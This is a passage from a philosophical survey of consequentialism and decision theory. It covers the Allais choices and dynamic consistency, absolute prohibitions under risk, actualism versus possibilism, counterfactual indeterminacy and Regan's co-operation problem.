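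Because of independence, a doctor who prefers to toss a coin to decide who gets the kidney must either count fairness as part of the outcome or reject one of the three conditions. Hammond recommends defining outcomes broadly enough to include everything ethically relevant. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies what outcomes contain, and he would rather debate what belongs in them.

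His own moral theory needs more assumptions, including one that is easy to doubt, that only each person's own probabilities matter, and not how one person's fate depends on another's. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies. In a second case, it decides whether both die or neither does. Each has an even chance of dying in both cases, so the assumption implies that the two prospects are equally good. Someone who prefers the first case because it avoids the risk of losing both people has to reject the assumption, or treat Bob's fate as part of Ann's personal outcome.

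### The Allais choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices that cause trouble for independence. A random draw from 100 tickets decides what you win.

| Ticket drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C | Lottery D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| 90 to 99 | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

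Many people choose B over A, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and C over D, because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is much larger. No utilities fit both choices. Let $0 have utility 0, $5 million have utility 1, and $1 million have utility *v*.

- B is better than A only if v > 0.89v + 0.10, which means v > 10/11.
- C is better than D only if 0.10 > 0.11v, which means v < 10/11.

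In each choice, the two lotteries differ only on tickets 90–100, where A is the same as C and B is the same as D. If what happens on tickets 1–89 makes no difference, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) turns the choices into two trees. In both, you first learn whether your ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, you get $1 million in the first tree and nothing in the second. If it isn't, both trees give you the same choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

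Suppose Frieda has Allais's preferences and, at the later node, prefers the certain million to the gamble. She then chooses the million at that node in both trees. In the first tree, this gives her the overall prospect B, which she prefers to A. In the second, it gives her D, although at the start she preferred C and could have had it by choosing the gamble. She has abandoned her plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

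If she expects to play safe in the second tree, she might also pay someone $100 before the draw to make her gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she will have $100 less than if she had chosen to gamble when the time came.

### Should Frieda change her mind?

One defence of Allais's preferences is that Frieda shouldn't treat the later node as a fresh start. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, holds that a risk she has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. In the second tree, she has just faced an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing, and that risk is still part of what she is choosing. At the later node she should therefore compare the whole of C with the whole of D, and gamble. In the first tree she should compare A with B, and play safe. She then carries out both plans and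 keeps her preferences, but violates consistency in subtrees.

It is natural to say the same about the kidney. Bob had his chance in the first toss, so giving Ann the kidney afterwards is no longer unfair to him. Frieda's case is less clear, because the doctor owed Bob a chance, whereas it is hard to see what Frieda could owe to the 89 tickets that weren't drawn.

Edward McClennen thinks that Frieda can be *resolute*, which means adopting the plan she likes best at the start and sticking to it. He agrees with Hammond that it would be irrational to end up with D, but denies that she has to change her preferences to avoid this. In a chapter called *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), he argues that Hammond's single principle contains several conditions on dynamic choice. One concerns how an agent should choose among complete plans at the start. Another is that the tree's structure makes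 no difference to what she should do. A resolute agent satisfies both, because she does in the tree exactly what she would have chosen in advance. But she rejects the idea that each later node is a new problem.

Hammond answers that an earlier recommendation has no force at the later node unless the agent regards keeping her resolution as ethically relevant, in which case the outcomes should include whether she kept it. He could say the same about a risk already borne. Winning $1 million after nearly losing everything would then be a different outcome from winning a million that was never in danger. The later nodes in the two trees would differ, and Frieda's preferences would satisfy every condition. This protects the theorem, but the theorem then excludes Allais's preferences only for people whose outcomes consist of sums of money.

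*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that even those people can escape. Rationality in this debate means serving one's ends well, so what Frieda should do depends on what her ends are. If her ends at each moment concern the prospects still open to her, she does well to play safe at the later node, and the prospect she preferred earlier is no longer relevant. If her ends continue to concern the prospects that were open at the start, she does well to gamble, and has no reason to follow her preferences about what remains. Each of Hammond's requirements makes sense on one of these views, but neither view supports both.

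A consequentialist will probably say that only outcomes are ends and prospects are just means to them. This makes the objection about the wasted $100 much stronger, because Frieda is certain to do worse by a standard she accepts. But if her attitudes to prospects don't matter in themselves, she also has no reason to insist on playing safe at the later node, so she can stick to her plan and keep the $100.

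### Choosing now and choosing later

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, describes a decision tree in which option A leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and option B leads to a choice between 3 and 4. An agent who could settle everything now would have four options. If she has to choose again later, she has only two options now, A and B, and can only predict her later choice. Levi denies that valuing acts by their consequences commits us to treating the two situations as the same problem.

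Teddy Seidenfeld defends Frieda in a similar way. He argues that if she knows she will play safe at the later node, C was never available to her, so she cannot have made a mistake by failing to get it. A defender of the tree principle can reply that only Frieda's own preferences prevent her from gambling, and that those preferences are what we are evaluating.

Levi also rejects the requirement that an agent's preferences form a complete ranking. Hammond says that even most critics of the standard theory accept this requirement. This matters for ethics because the Schefflerian rule, which lets people give extra weight to their own interests, doesn't produce a complete ranking. Among Edouard's options, for example, act 1 outranks act 2, but act 4, giving everything to charity, is unranked against both. If all three are available, he may do act 1 or act 4, but not act 2.

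Suppose Edouard must first decide whether to do act 1, and if he doesn't, he will choose between acts 2 and 4. He may turn down act 1, since that could lead to act 4. At the second choice, act 2 is permissible, because nothing still available outranks it. If he does act 2, he will have arrived by permissible steps at an act that would have been wrong if he had chosen from all three at once. To prevent this, the rule could say that someone who turns down act 1 must go on to do act 4. That seems sensible, but it requires him to consider an option he no longer has.

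Constraints can cause the same problem if they depend on time. Suppose Abe's ranking on any day subtracts 3 points for each promise he breaks that day and 1 point for each promise he breaks on another day. Next week, he will be able to break one promise to avoid breaking two the week after.

| | Score today | Score next week |
|---|---|---|
| Break one promise next week | −1 | −3 |
| Break two promises the week after | −2 | −2 |

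Abe should arrange to break one promise if he has to settle the matter today, but refuse to break it if he waits. The same outcomes are attainable either way, so his theory violates Hammond's conditions. A ranking that is relative to Abe but stays the same over time doesn't have this problem. So the conditions allow constraints that depend only on the agent but exclude those that also depend on the date. A deontologist might reply that arranging today to break a promise next week is itself wrong today. But this adds a feature to one of the outcomes, and she would have to explain why it belongs there.

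### Mistakes and bad luck

Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the argument in terms of regret, using an example from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial to him until he realises that he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. If he buys the radio, he will regret a mistake he could have foreseen, unlike someone who takes a good bet and loses.

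Hammond begins with comparisons of which of two prospects, if either, would be regrettable. He calls these comparisons *prerational* if some rule for behaving in every possible decision tree would always avoid regrettable results. He proves that they are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a related condition for events with unknown probabilities. Together with continuity and some further assumptions, these conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility.

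Completeness assumes very little in this version, because two prospects count as equally good whenever neither would be regrettable. Transitivity is the condition that excludes gaps in a ranking. Suppose Dana can either drive Luis or work, and would regret neither choice, whether the work paid $500 or $510. Hammond's definition then makes driving as good as each job, so by transitivity the jobs must be equally good too. But she would regret taking $500 when she could have had $510. Dana could answer that two options aren't equally good just because she would regret neither.

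The new version also doesn't settle the dispute about Frieda. We can call her choice of the safe million in the second tree a mistake if we compare D with C, or sensible if we compare only the options still available. Hammond's rule has to get both comparisons right, a requirement that Machina and McClennen reject in different ways.

### One utility for each outcome

Even if only outcomes matter to someone, we need a further assumption to explain her choices by assigning a utility to each outcome, as Perea (2025) shows in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*. He considers games in which people move in turn and distinguishes two kinds of consequentialism.

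- *Preference-based*: a player's preference between two strategies depends only on the probabilities that each strategy gives to the outcomes.
- *Utility-based*: each outcome has a single utility, and the player prefers strategies with higher expected utility.

The utility-based kind implies the preference-based kind, but Perea gives a counterexample to the converse. Player 1 chooses *a* or *b*. After *a*, player 1 chooses *c* or *d* while player 2 chooses *e* or *f*. The game ends if they choose *c* and *e*, or *d* and *f*. After any other pair, or after *b*, player 3 chooses *g* or *h* without knowing which of these moves led to his turn. The table gives the outcome for each combination, with player 1's utility in brackets.

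| Player 1's strategy | *e* and *g* | *f* and *g* | *e* and *h* | *f* and *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *c* | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| *a*, then *d* | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
| *b* | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

The outcome z₁ has two different utilities. We can add a constant to every number in a column without changing player 1's preferences, but no choice of constants gives z₁ the same utility in both places. Because z₇ must have the same utility in the first two columns, those columns need the same constant. For the same reason, the second and fourth columns need the same constant because of z₂, and the third and fourth because of z₈. All four constants are therefore equal, so z₁ still has two utilities.

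Player 1 nevertheless trivially satisfies the preference-based definition. That definition rules something out only if her belief about the other players could change without changing the outcome probabilities of either strategy being compared. That is impossible in this game, because the outcome probabilities of any two strategies determine her entire belief. Her preferences even seem intransitive. She appears indifferent between z₇ and z₂, and between z₂ and z₈, yet seems to prefer z₇ to z₁ and z₁ to z₈.

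Perea proves that the two definitions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past moves, or if there are only two players and both remember what they knew and did. He assumes that no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. He also assumes that the player maximises expected utility in the weaker sense that the table allows, where an outcome's utility can vary. The two-player case includes one person with a good memory facing only chance, if we treat chance as the second player. The gap doesn't appear in Hammond's theorem either, because his norm has to cover every possible tree, while Perea's player faces only one game.

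Perea defines an outcome as the series of moves that people actually make, but notes that a player might care about more than those moves. Suppose you are leaving a room after an argument with Barbara, and you would slam the door only if you thought she would have shouted at you if you had stayed. Your preference depends on something that doesn't happen. You count as a consequentialist only if the outcome includes what Barbara would have done, much as modal consequentialism counts Bob's lost chance of a kidney as part of the outcome.

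### Absolute prohibitions and tiny risks

A driver, for example, has to deliver medicine to a remote clinic. She accepts an absolute prohibition on killing, but not on letting people die. Every journey carries some risk that she will hit and kill a pedestrian. The last three columns show different ways to represent her prohibition. Under the finite penalty, one killing is as bad as the deaths of 1,000 patients.

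| Option | Chance of killing someone | Patients saved | Infinite penalty | Lexical priority | Finite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | first | 0 |
| Take the long road | 1 in a million | 40 | −∞ | second | 39.999 |
| Take the short road | 2 in a million | 50 | −∞ | third | 49.998 |
| Drive through a crowd | certain | 50 | −∞ | last | −950 |

An infinite penalty gives absurd results. Even a one-in-a-million chance of incurring it makes the expected penalty infinite, so the driver must stay at home. If she can't stay at home, her three journeys tie because each has an infinite expected penalty, and she may drive through the crowd.

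Lexical priority at least puts the journeys in a reasonable order. She first compares the chances of killing someone and considers the patients only if those chances are exactly equal. But she must still stay at home, and if she has to go, she must let ten more patients die to reduce her chance of killing someone by one in a million. In real life, two options will almost never carry exactly the same risk of killing, so the second part of her theory, the requirement to save as many patients as she can, will almost never affect her choice.

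Surprisingly, this theory satisfies all of Hammond's conditions except continuity. Hammond gives an example of the same form, with three outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*. The agent always minimises the probability of *c* and, among options that tie on this, maximises the probability of *a*. Let *c* be killing someone, *b* staying at home, and *a* delivering the medicine safely. If the journey carries any chance of killing someone, however small, she prefers to stay at home. If the chance is exactly zero, she prefers the journey. Continuity rules out this sudden change in preference. In 1992 Hammond described continuity as "minor but necessary", but it is not minor for an absolutist, because it is the one condition her theory violates.

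An absolutist might try to ignore very small risks. Suppose the driver may disregard any chance of killing someone below 1 in 1,000. If the chance on each journey is 1 in 2,000, she may make each of 1,000 journeys. But her chance of killing at least one person over all of them is about 39 per cent. If she had to approve the whole series in advance, her theory would forbid it. Her verdict therefore depends on whether she decides once or 1,000 times, which the tree principle rules out.

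She could also say that her prohibition covers only acts she knows will kill someone. This is a reasonable reading of many traditional prohibitions, and it allows her to deliver the medicine. But she then needs a separate theory of which risks she may take.

### When agreement under certainty isn't enough

The finite penalty avoids these difficulties. Under it, the driver should take the short road and never drive through the crowd. If fewer than 1,000 patients are ever at stake, it also gives the same verdict as lexical priority in every choice between *certain* outcomes, because one killing outweighs all the patients at stake. But the two theories differ on whether she should leave the house.

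Theories can also differ about risk even if they contain no prohibitions. Suppose that saving more people is better under both of two theories, so they agree whenever the agent knows how many people each option will save. Under the first, she should maximise the expected number saved, and under the second, the expected square root of that number. She can save four people for certain or take an even chance of saving nine or no one. Under the first theory, these options score 4 and 4.5, so she should gamble. Under the second, they score 2 and 1.5, so she should save the four.

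This limits what we can learn from theorems about choices whose outcomes are certain. Brown's theorem gives the conditions under which one ranking of worlds fits all of a theory's verdicts, but the ranking doesn't show how *much* better one world is than another. To find a counterpart that also gives the right verdicts under risk, we need the original theory's verdicts on risky choices. If those verdicts satisfy Hammond's conditions, including continuity, they fix the utilities apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. If the original theory gives no verdicts on risky choices, many counterparts are possible, and we have no basis for calling one of them correct.

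In considering deontology under risk, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They conclude that it can accommodate some plausible versions of deontology but has more trouble with others, so it isn't exclusively consequentialist but may not be neutral either. Seth Lazar starts from the problem that deontologists have often had little to say about how to act when we are unsure of the facts, and he uses decision theory to address it.

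The two projects suggest different responses to the driver. Her lexical prohibition is useful evidence if we want to know how neutral decision theory is, because it is a coherent moral view that conflicts with a standard axiom. But it looks like a failure if we want to give deontologists practical advice, because it requires her to stay at home whatever the patients need. We might then prefer a finite penalty, even though it would require her to kill one person if that were the only way to save 1,001.

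We could also derive the penalty from her judgements about risk. Suppose she would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone to save ten more patients, but no higher chance. The penalty must then be 10 ÷ 0.0001, or 100,000 patients. If she also insists that she may never knowingly kill one person, even to save a million, no finite penalty fits both judgements. She has to revise one of them, or explain why knowingly killing someone is worse than any number of risks that add up to the same expected number of deaths.

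## Which acts are compared, and what would have happened otherwise?

The driver with the medicine had four options and could take exactly one. She could also start the car, which wasn't one of the four. Starting the car is compatible with taking the long road, taking the short road or driving through the crowd, so whether she ought to start it may depend on which way she would then go. Consequentialists disagree about acts like this even when they agree completely about which outcomes are best.

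### Raising one arm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example that Frank Jackson published in 2014. In it, you can raise both arms, either arm alone, or neither at a given moment. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What you do | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both arms | wonderful things | 10 |
| Raise only the right arm | OK things | 0 |
| Raise neither arm | OK things | 0 |
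| Raise only the left arm | dreadful things | −10 |

You are completely free to raise or not raise each arm, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you will not raise your right. Should you raise your left arm?

Suppose the best thing you can do is raise both arms, but if you raised your left arm, you wouldn't raise the right one too, and dreadful things would happen. If you kept your left arm down, things would be OK. *Actualists* deny that you ought to raise your left arm, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if the agent did it, including what she would freely do as well or afterwards. *Possibilists* think you ought to raise it, because you ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to you, and you can't raise both arms without raising the left.

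A related dispute is about which acts we should judge directly by their outcomes. *Omnists* judge every option this way, however little it specifies. *Maximalists* judge only maximal options this way. A maximal option specifies everything the agent would do from then on, so it is not part of any larger option. Maximalists hold that you ought to do a smaller act if it is part of the maximal option you ought to take. In this case, omnists agree with actualists that you should keep your left arm down, and maximalists agree with possibilists that you should raise it.

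### Two requirements that nobody could meet

In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates his argument with Tom, a teacher whose pupils will learn best if he opens the window to let in air and shuts the door to keep out noise. If Tom ought to do both, then presumably he ought to do each. But under the utilitarianism Castañeda criticizes, Tom ought to do something only if it would produce more good than any alternative. Opening the window and shutting the door would therefore each have to be better than the other.

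Lars Bergström replied that these acts are not alternatives, because Tom can do both. This removes the contradiction, and it is a good reason to insist that the options on a menu be mutually exclusive. But we still need to know what to compare a given act with. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, examines a common answer, that you ought to do something if and only if the outcome of doing it is better than the outcome of not doing it. In Jackson's case this leads to two requirements:

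- Raising both arms would be wonderful, and not raising both would be OK at best. So you ought to raise both.
- Keeping your left arm down would be OK, and raising it would be dreadful. So you ought to keep it down.

You can't meet both requirements, though each comes from the same ranking and the same instruction to do what has the better outcome.

The conflict disappears if we compare each act with *every* act that is incompatible with it. Raising both arms is better than keeping your left arm down and incompatible with it, so you are no longer required to keep your left arm down. Nair proves that this rule always satisfies *agglomeration*, the principle that if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do both. The proof assumes that each act has one outcome and that one outcome is better than all the others.

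This rule still has the odd implication that you ought to raise both arms, but it is not the case that you ought to raise the left one. This violates *inheritance*, the principle that if you ought to do A, and doing A entails doing B, then you ought to do B. We rely on inheritance when we infer that someone who ought to drive at less than 50 miles per hour ought not to drive at 53. Possibilists can keep both principles, because they judge raising your left arm by the best outcome in which you raise it.

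| What we compare | Ought you to raise both? | Ought you to raise the left? | Ought you to keep the left down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act's outcome with the outcome of not doing it | yes | no | yes |
| The act's outcome with that of every incompatible act | yes | no | no |
| The best outcome in which you do it with the best in which you don't | yes | yes | no |
| The worst outcome in which you do it with the worst in which you don't | yes | no | yes |

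The rule in the last row has conflicting requirements even if you *would* raise your right arm along with your left, though the rule might appeal to a cautious person.

All four rules use the same ranking of outcomes. Nair uses this against James Dreier, who thinks that the important differences between moral theories concern what makes outcomes better. To present possibilism as a theory that compares an act's own outcome with the outcome of not doing it, we would have to change the ranking. For any act, such as raising your left arm, no outcome in which you don't do it could rank between two outcomes in which you do. But reading a very good book may be better than reading nothing, which may be better than reading a very bad book. It would be uncharitable to suppose that possibilists deny this. It is much more natural to say that they agree with actualists about the value of outcomes but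 disagree about how that value bears on what we ought to do.

Brown's theorem does not capture this disagreement, because his menus consist of complete worlds. If the options are the four worlds in Jackson's case, both camps choose the one in which you raise both arms. They disagree only about an act that occurs in two of those worlds.

### What she could do and what she would do

Holly Smith's 1978 example of Professor Procrastinate shows why the dispute between possibilists and actualists remains unresolved. A graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no offer. She could write the comments, but she wouldn't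 if she agreed to. Possibilists say that she ought to agree, and actualists say that she ought to decline.

In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe the drawbacks of each answer. Suppose that Alice's former partner has invited her to his wedding. The best thing she could do is go and stay sober, but if she went, she would get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists say that she ought to accept. They can add that she has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she would drink if she went. This softens the verdict, but she still has an unconditional obligation to accept, even though three people would die if she did.

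Actualism, however, lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. The professor could easily write the comments, and only her laziness relieves her of the duty to agree. In an extreme case, an actualist might have to say that someone ought to murder five people because she would otherwise murder six, even though she could murder nobody. Both camps claim to require the agent to bring about the best outcome. Possibilists take this to mean the best outcome she *can* bring about over time, while actualists want her to act so that the best outcome *would* result.

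*Securitists* ask what the agent can ensure by what she does or decides now. If you can simply raise both arms, you ought to do so, and it is no excuse that you would in fact raise only one. Alice's case may be different if no decision she makes today would keep her sober at the wedding. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish the cases, but it creates a problem about time.

Suppose Alice can spend the evening of the wedding at home, either doing research, worth 15, or playing video games, worth 5. Whatever she decides beforehand, she would play video games when the time came. If she went to the wedding, she would get drunk, which would be worth −20. Today, the best evening she can secure is one spent playing video games, so it is true today that she ought to play them that evening. But once she is at home, she can start her research immediately, so she ought to do that. The earlier requirement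 is certain to lapse before she can act on it, even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime. Cohen and Timmerman argue that every version of actualism and securitism has this problem. Possibilists avoid it, because their verdicts do not depend on Alice's predictions about herself.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

These views all refer to *the* outcome of an act. As Nair points out, this assumes that for each act there is exactly one complete world that would have been actual if the agent had done it.

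Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks this assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Your visit to the pub has no consequences, because it never happened. A consequentialist must therefore compare what did happen with what *would* have happened if you had gone. But suppose someone would then have tossed a coin. One could claim that it would have come up heads, or that it would have come up tails, but Hájek considers both claims false. Followers of Robert Stalnaker consider them indeterminate, so neither claim is true on either view. The same goes for claims about later chance events, such as which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and these events determine who exists in every later generation.

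Even if the world is deterministic, so that its state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything afterwards, there may be no fact about whether going to the pub would have been better than helping the old lady. The description "you go to the pub" leaves open exactly when you arrive, and arriving a millisecond later could change who is eventually conceived, and so whether the distant future contains more saints or more tyrants. Nothing in the description determines which of these futures would have followed.

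Describing the act more precisely, as arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second and not 18, doesn't help, because you can't choose between those arrival times. Hájek calls this problem *clumsiness* and distinguishes it from *cluelessness*, our ignorance of the distant effects of what we do. If God told you which millisecond would be best, you would no longer be clueless, but you still couldn't time your arrival so exactly. So any act specific enough to have a single outcome is too specific for anyone to choose. Maximalism doesn't help either, because even the most detailed option you can choose leaves out such differences. Besides, in a deterministic world the future depends on the state of the whole world, and your own movements are a tiny part of that.

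Some philosophers accept that, for each act, there is a complete history that would have followed it, and that these facts are primitive, meaning that nothing further explains them. Hájek objects that this requires an endless supply of facts with no basis in anything that actually exists. You can check a prediction about a real coin toss by watching the coin land, but nothing ever settles how a coin would have landed if nobody tosses it. A consequentialist can accept the primitive facts without contradiction, but doing so means making a claim about the nature of the world that few people expect from an ethical theory.

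Assumptions about what would have happened can also affect whether agents can comply with the theory. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) requires that an agent with finitely many alternatives can always do something such that, if she did it, she would be complying. He argues that a consequentialism based on actual outcomes fails this test, given some standard assumptions about free will and counterfactuals. The test is stricter than Brown's condition that every menu contain a permissible option, because a permissible option might not have been permissible if the agent had taken it.

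### From outcomes to prospects

Hájek first considers whether consequentialists could avoid the difficulty by counting only short-term effects, described in general terms. He gives an example to show that they can't. A psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, because the coin might land tails. A theory based only on what would happen therefore fails to explain how wrong it would be to connect the device.

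Hájek himself proposes replacing outcomes with prospects and calling an act right if no alternative has a higher expected value. Probabilities are much less sensitive to small differences than outcomes are, so a millisecond's delay on the way to the pub makes almost no difference to the chance of any particular future. Comparisons between probabilities are more stable still. If you drop balls through a board of pegs, you can't predict where any one ball will land, but you know that moving the release point to the left will shift the whole pile to the left. Hájek thinks we can similarly be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a better prospect than going on a killing spree.

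Consequentialists who compare prospects need more than a ranking of outcomes, and they must accept that the right act may be one that the agent *knows* does not have the best outcome. Suppose one of two identical boxes contains a cure for ten people and the other contains a gas that will kill them. A third box contains a cure for nine of the ten. Opening the third box has by far the best prospect, but the agent knows that opening one of the other two would have a better outcome.

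Consequentialists must also decide which probabilities to use. If we use objective chances, the right act may depend on facts that nobody could have known. If we use the agent's own degrees of belief, she can apply the theory more easily, but almost any act could be right for someone with sufficiently strange beliefs. Hájek therefore wants to restrict the beliefs that count, for example by requiring them to match the objective chances when the agent knows them. The problem resembles the one about describing outcomes, where we had to limit which distinctions could affect the ranking. Even reasonable beliefs may be too vague to determine which of two acts has the better prospect, and then there may be no fact about which is right.

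Prospects do not settle the argument between actualists and possibilists. Let *p* be the probability that you will raise your right arm if you raise your left. With the values in Jackson's case, the prospect of raising your left arm is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

and keeping it down is worth 0. An actualist who uses prospects will tell you to raise it only if *p* is above one half. A possibilist will reply that *p* is irrelevant, because raising your right arm is up to you.

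### Motives, rules and beliefs

Motives and rules have consequences, as acts do. According to *global consequentialism*, we should judge them, and anything else that can be right or wrong, by the same standard as acts. The best motive can then lead to a wrong act, just as the best rule to teach children can forbid an act that would do some good.

Suppose that over Dana's lifetime, a firm commitment to keeping promises would produce 100 units of wellbeing, while a habit of weighing each promise against the benefits of breaking it would produce 80. One Saturday, this commitment leads her to keep her promise to drive Luis to the hospital, which produces 10 units, when going to work would have produced 12. By the global standard, she has the right motive and does the wrong thing because of it. Philosophers call this *blameless wrongdoing*, because it seems harsh to blame somebody for acting on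 the motive she ought to have.

Bart Streumer argued that blameless wrongdoing is impossible, and that a variety of consequentialism he calls "semi-global" is false because it implies otherwise. Brown (2005), in *Blameless wrongdoing and agglomeration*, replied that the argument was not new and that it relied on agglomeration without saying so. Applied to Dana, the reasoning would be:

1. Dana ought to have the firm commitment.
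2. She ought to go to work on Saturday.
3. By agglomeration, she ought to have the firm commitment *and* go to work.
4. But if her commitment is firm enough, she can't do both, and nobody ought to do what she can't.

Brown pointed out that the semi-global consequentialist can reject agglomeration, in which case the third step no longer follows. Streumer (2005), in *Semi-global consequentialism and blameless wrongdoing*, conceded that he needed the principle but denied that rejecting it was enough to save the view. Without agglomeration, the theory no longer imposes any single requirement that Dana can't meet. But it still imposes two requirements that she can't meet together, and it doesn't settle which one she should meet.

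Another approach treats combinations of a motive and an act as the options, much as maximalists treat combinations of acts. If Dana can't go to work while having the firm commitment, her best combination is to have it and drive Luis, for a total of 100. She then does nothing wrong on Saturday. But a consequentialist who says this no longer judges the drive by its own results, which were worse than those of going to work. If Dana *can* act against her commitment, her best combination is to have it and go to work anyway, for a total of 102. The two requirements are then compatible, and the only problem is that she will probably fail to meet one of them.

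Accepting a moral theory also has consequences. Vinding (2023), in *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*, argues against giving weight only to global consequentialism. If the theory is inconsistent, we have a reason to reject it. If it is consistent, nothing derived from it can count against it, so someone who accepts only this theory has no way of finding out that she is wrong. Vinding considers this implausibly dogmatic, and says the same about accepting any other single criterion.

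The second half of this argument seems weak. No consistent theory can be refuted from its own premises, but people who hold one can still find a case or a principle more convincing than the theory. Vinding would say that such a person has stopped being a pure consequentialist. That is true, but people ordinarily change their minds this way.

Vinding's argument about the effects of being a pure consequentialist is stronger. Other people may see her as dogmatic and distrust her, and relying on one criterion for everything may make her thinking rigid. Hiding her view would not help much, since deception has its own risks. If these effects are bad enough, consequentialism itself implies that people ought not to accept only consequentialism. As he says, this would not make the theory inconsistent or false. It would be another case in which the best thing to believe differs from the truth, like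 the gas that turns everyone into deontologists.

### When two people choose

Donald Regan described a different kind of conflict in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can affect what the other does, and the value of the outcome depends on what both of them do.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
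| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button, the outcome is worth 6. Each acts rightly, because if he alone had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 0. Yet if both had pushed, it would have been worth 10. They have the same aim and rank the outcomes the same way, and neither makes a mistake. If we treated the pair as a single agent with four options, only pushing both buttons would be right.

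The problem remains when agents use probabilities. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *q*, pushing has an expected value of 10*q* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*). He should push only if *q* is above 3/8. If each thinks the other's probability of pushing is below 3/8, neither will push.

Regan wanted a theory with a stronger guarantee, that the people who follow it, whether one or several, will produce the best outcome they can together, given what everyone else does. He argued that no theory can guarantee this if following it depends only on which acts people perform. The buttons example shows why, assuming that the theory always permits each person at least one act, whatever the other person does.

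1. Suppose neither pushes. They can't both be following the theory, because together they could have produced 10. So at least one of them, say Whiff, is acting wrongly.
2. The theory must therefore tell Whiff to push when Poof doesn't.
3. If Whiff does so, the outcome is worth 0. If he is the only one following the theory, he could have produced 6 by not pushing. If Poof is following it too, they could have produced 10. Either way, the guarantee fails.

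Under Regan's alternative, *co-operative utilitarianism*, each person should join with everyone else who is willing to co-operate, and together they should produce the best outcome possible given what the non-co-operators do. Whiff must first find out whether Poof is willing to co-operate. If he is, they should both push. If he isn't, and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. This gives the pair the outcome they want, but it makes right action depend on people's attitudes and on how they reach their decisions. Most consequentialists have tried to keep these out of the criterion of rightness, which is why they could say that the yacht thief acted permissibly.

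In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) looks for a solution closer to ordinary act-consequentialism. He asks whether people who always do what is right are guaranteed to bring about the best results they could produce together. His opening example is the German government's appeal to households to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Critics replied that one household's heating makes no noticeable difference. If they were right, each household might be justified in ignoring the appeal, even though all of them together ought to use less gas.

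Baum draws on game theory to develop *Multi-Agent Consequentialism*, a generalised theory for situations in which several people choose. He argues that in a broad class of cases the theory can guarantee that a group achieves the best outcome if all its members act rightly, but that in another important class it can't. He does not think this is a reason to reject the theory. If he is right, consequentialists have to accept that a group can sometimes fall short of the best outcome even if none of its members acted wrongly.

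## Where does the ranking of outcomes come from?

In the table for Whiff and Poof, we assumed that one outcome is worth 10 and another 6. Consistency doesn't determine such numbers. Suppose Victor thinks everyone ought to cause as much suffering as possible. He ranks outcomes with more total suffering as better, and under risk he maximises expected suffering. His ranking is complete and transitive, gives everyone the same aim and satisfies the expected utility axioms. Reversing a ranking preserves all these properties, so Victor is exactly as consistent as someone who wants to minimise expected suffering. He is also a consequentialist by Brown's definition. To reject his theory, we have to make a claim about value, such as that suffering is bad.

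### Utility and goodness

Decision theorists use *utility* for a number that represents a person's preferences. Victor prefers a torture chamber to a hospital, so the torture chamber has a higher utility for him. This doesn't explain his preference, because the utility is higher only *because* he has that preference. *Goodness* is different from utility, since a person can prefer the worse of two things.

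If we equate what a person prefers with what is better, we can no longer say that Victor prefers worse outcomes to better ones. And if whatever a person prefers is by definition best for her, self-sacrifice becomes impossible, much as psychological egoism makes unselfishness impossible.

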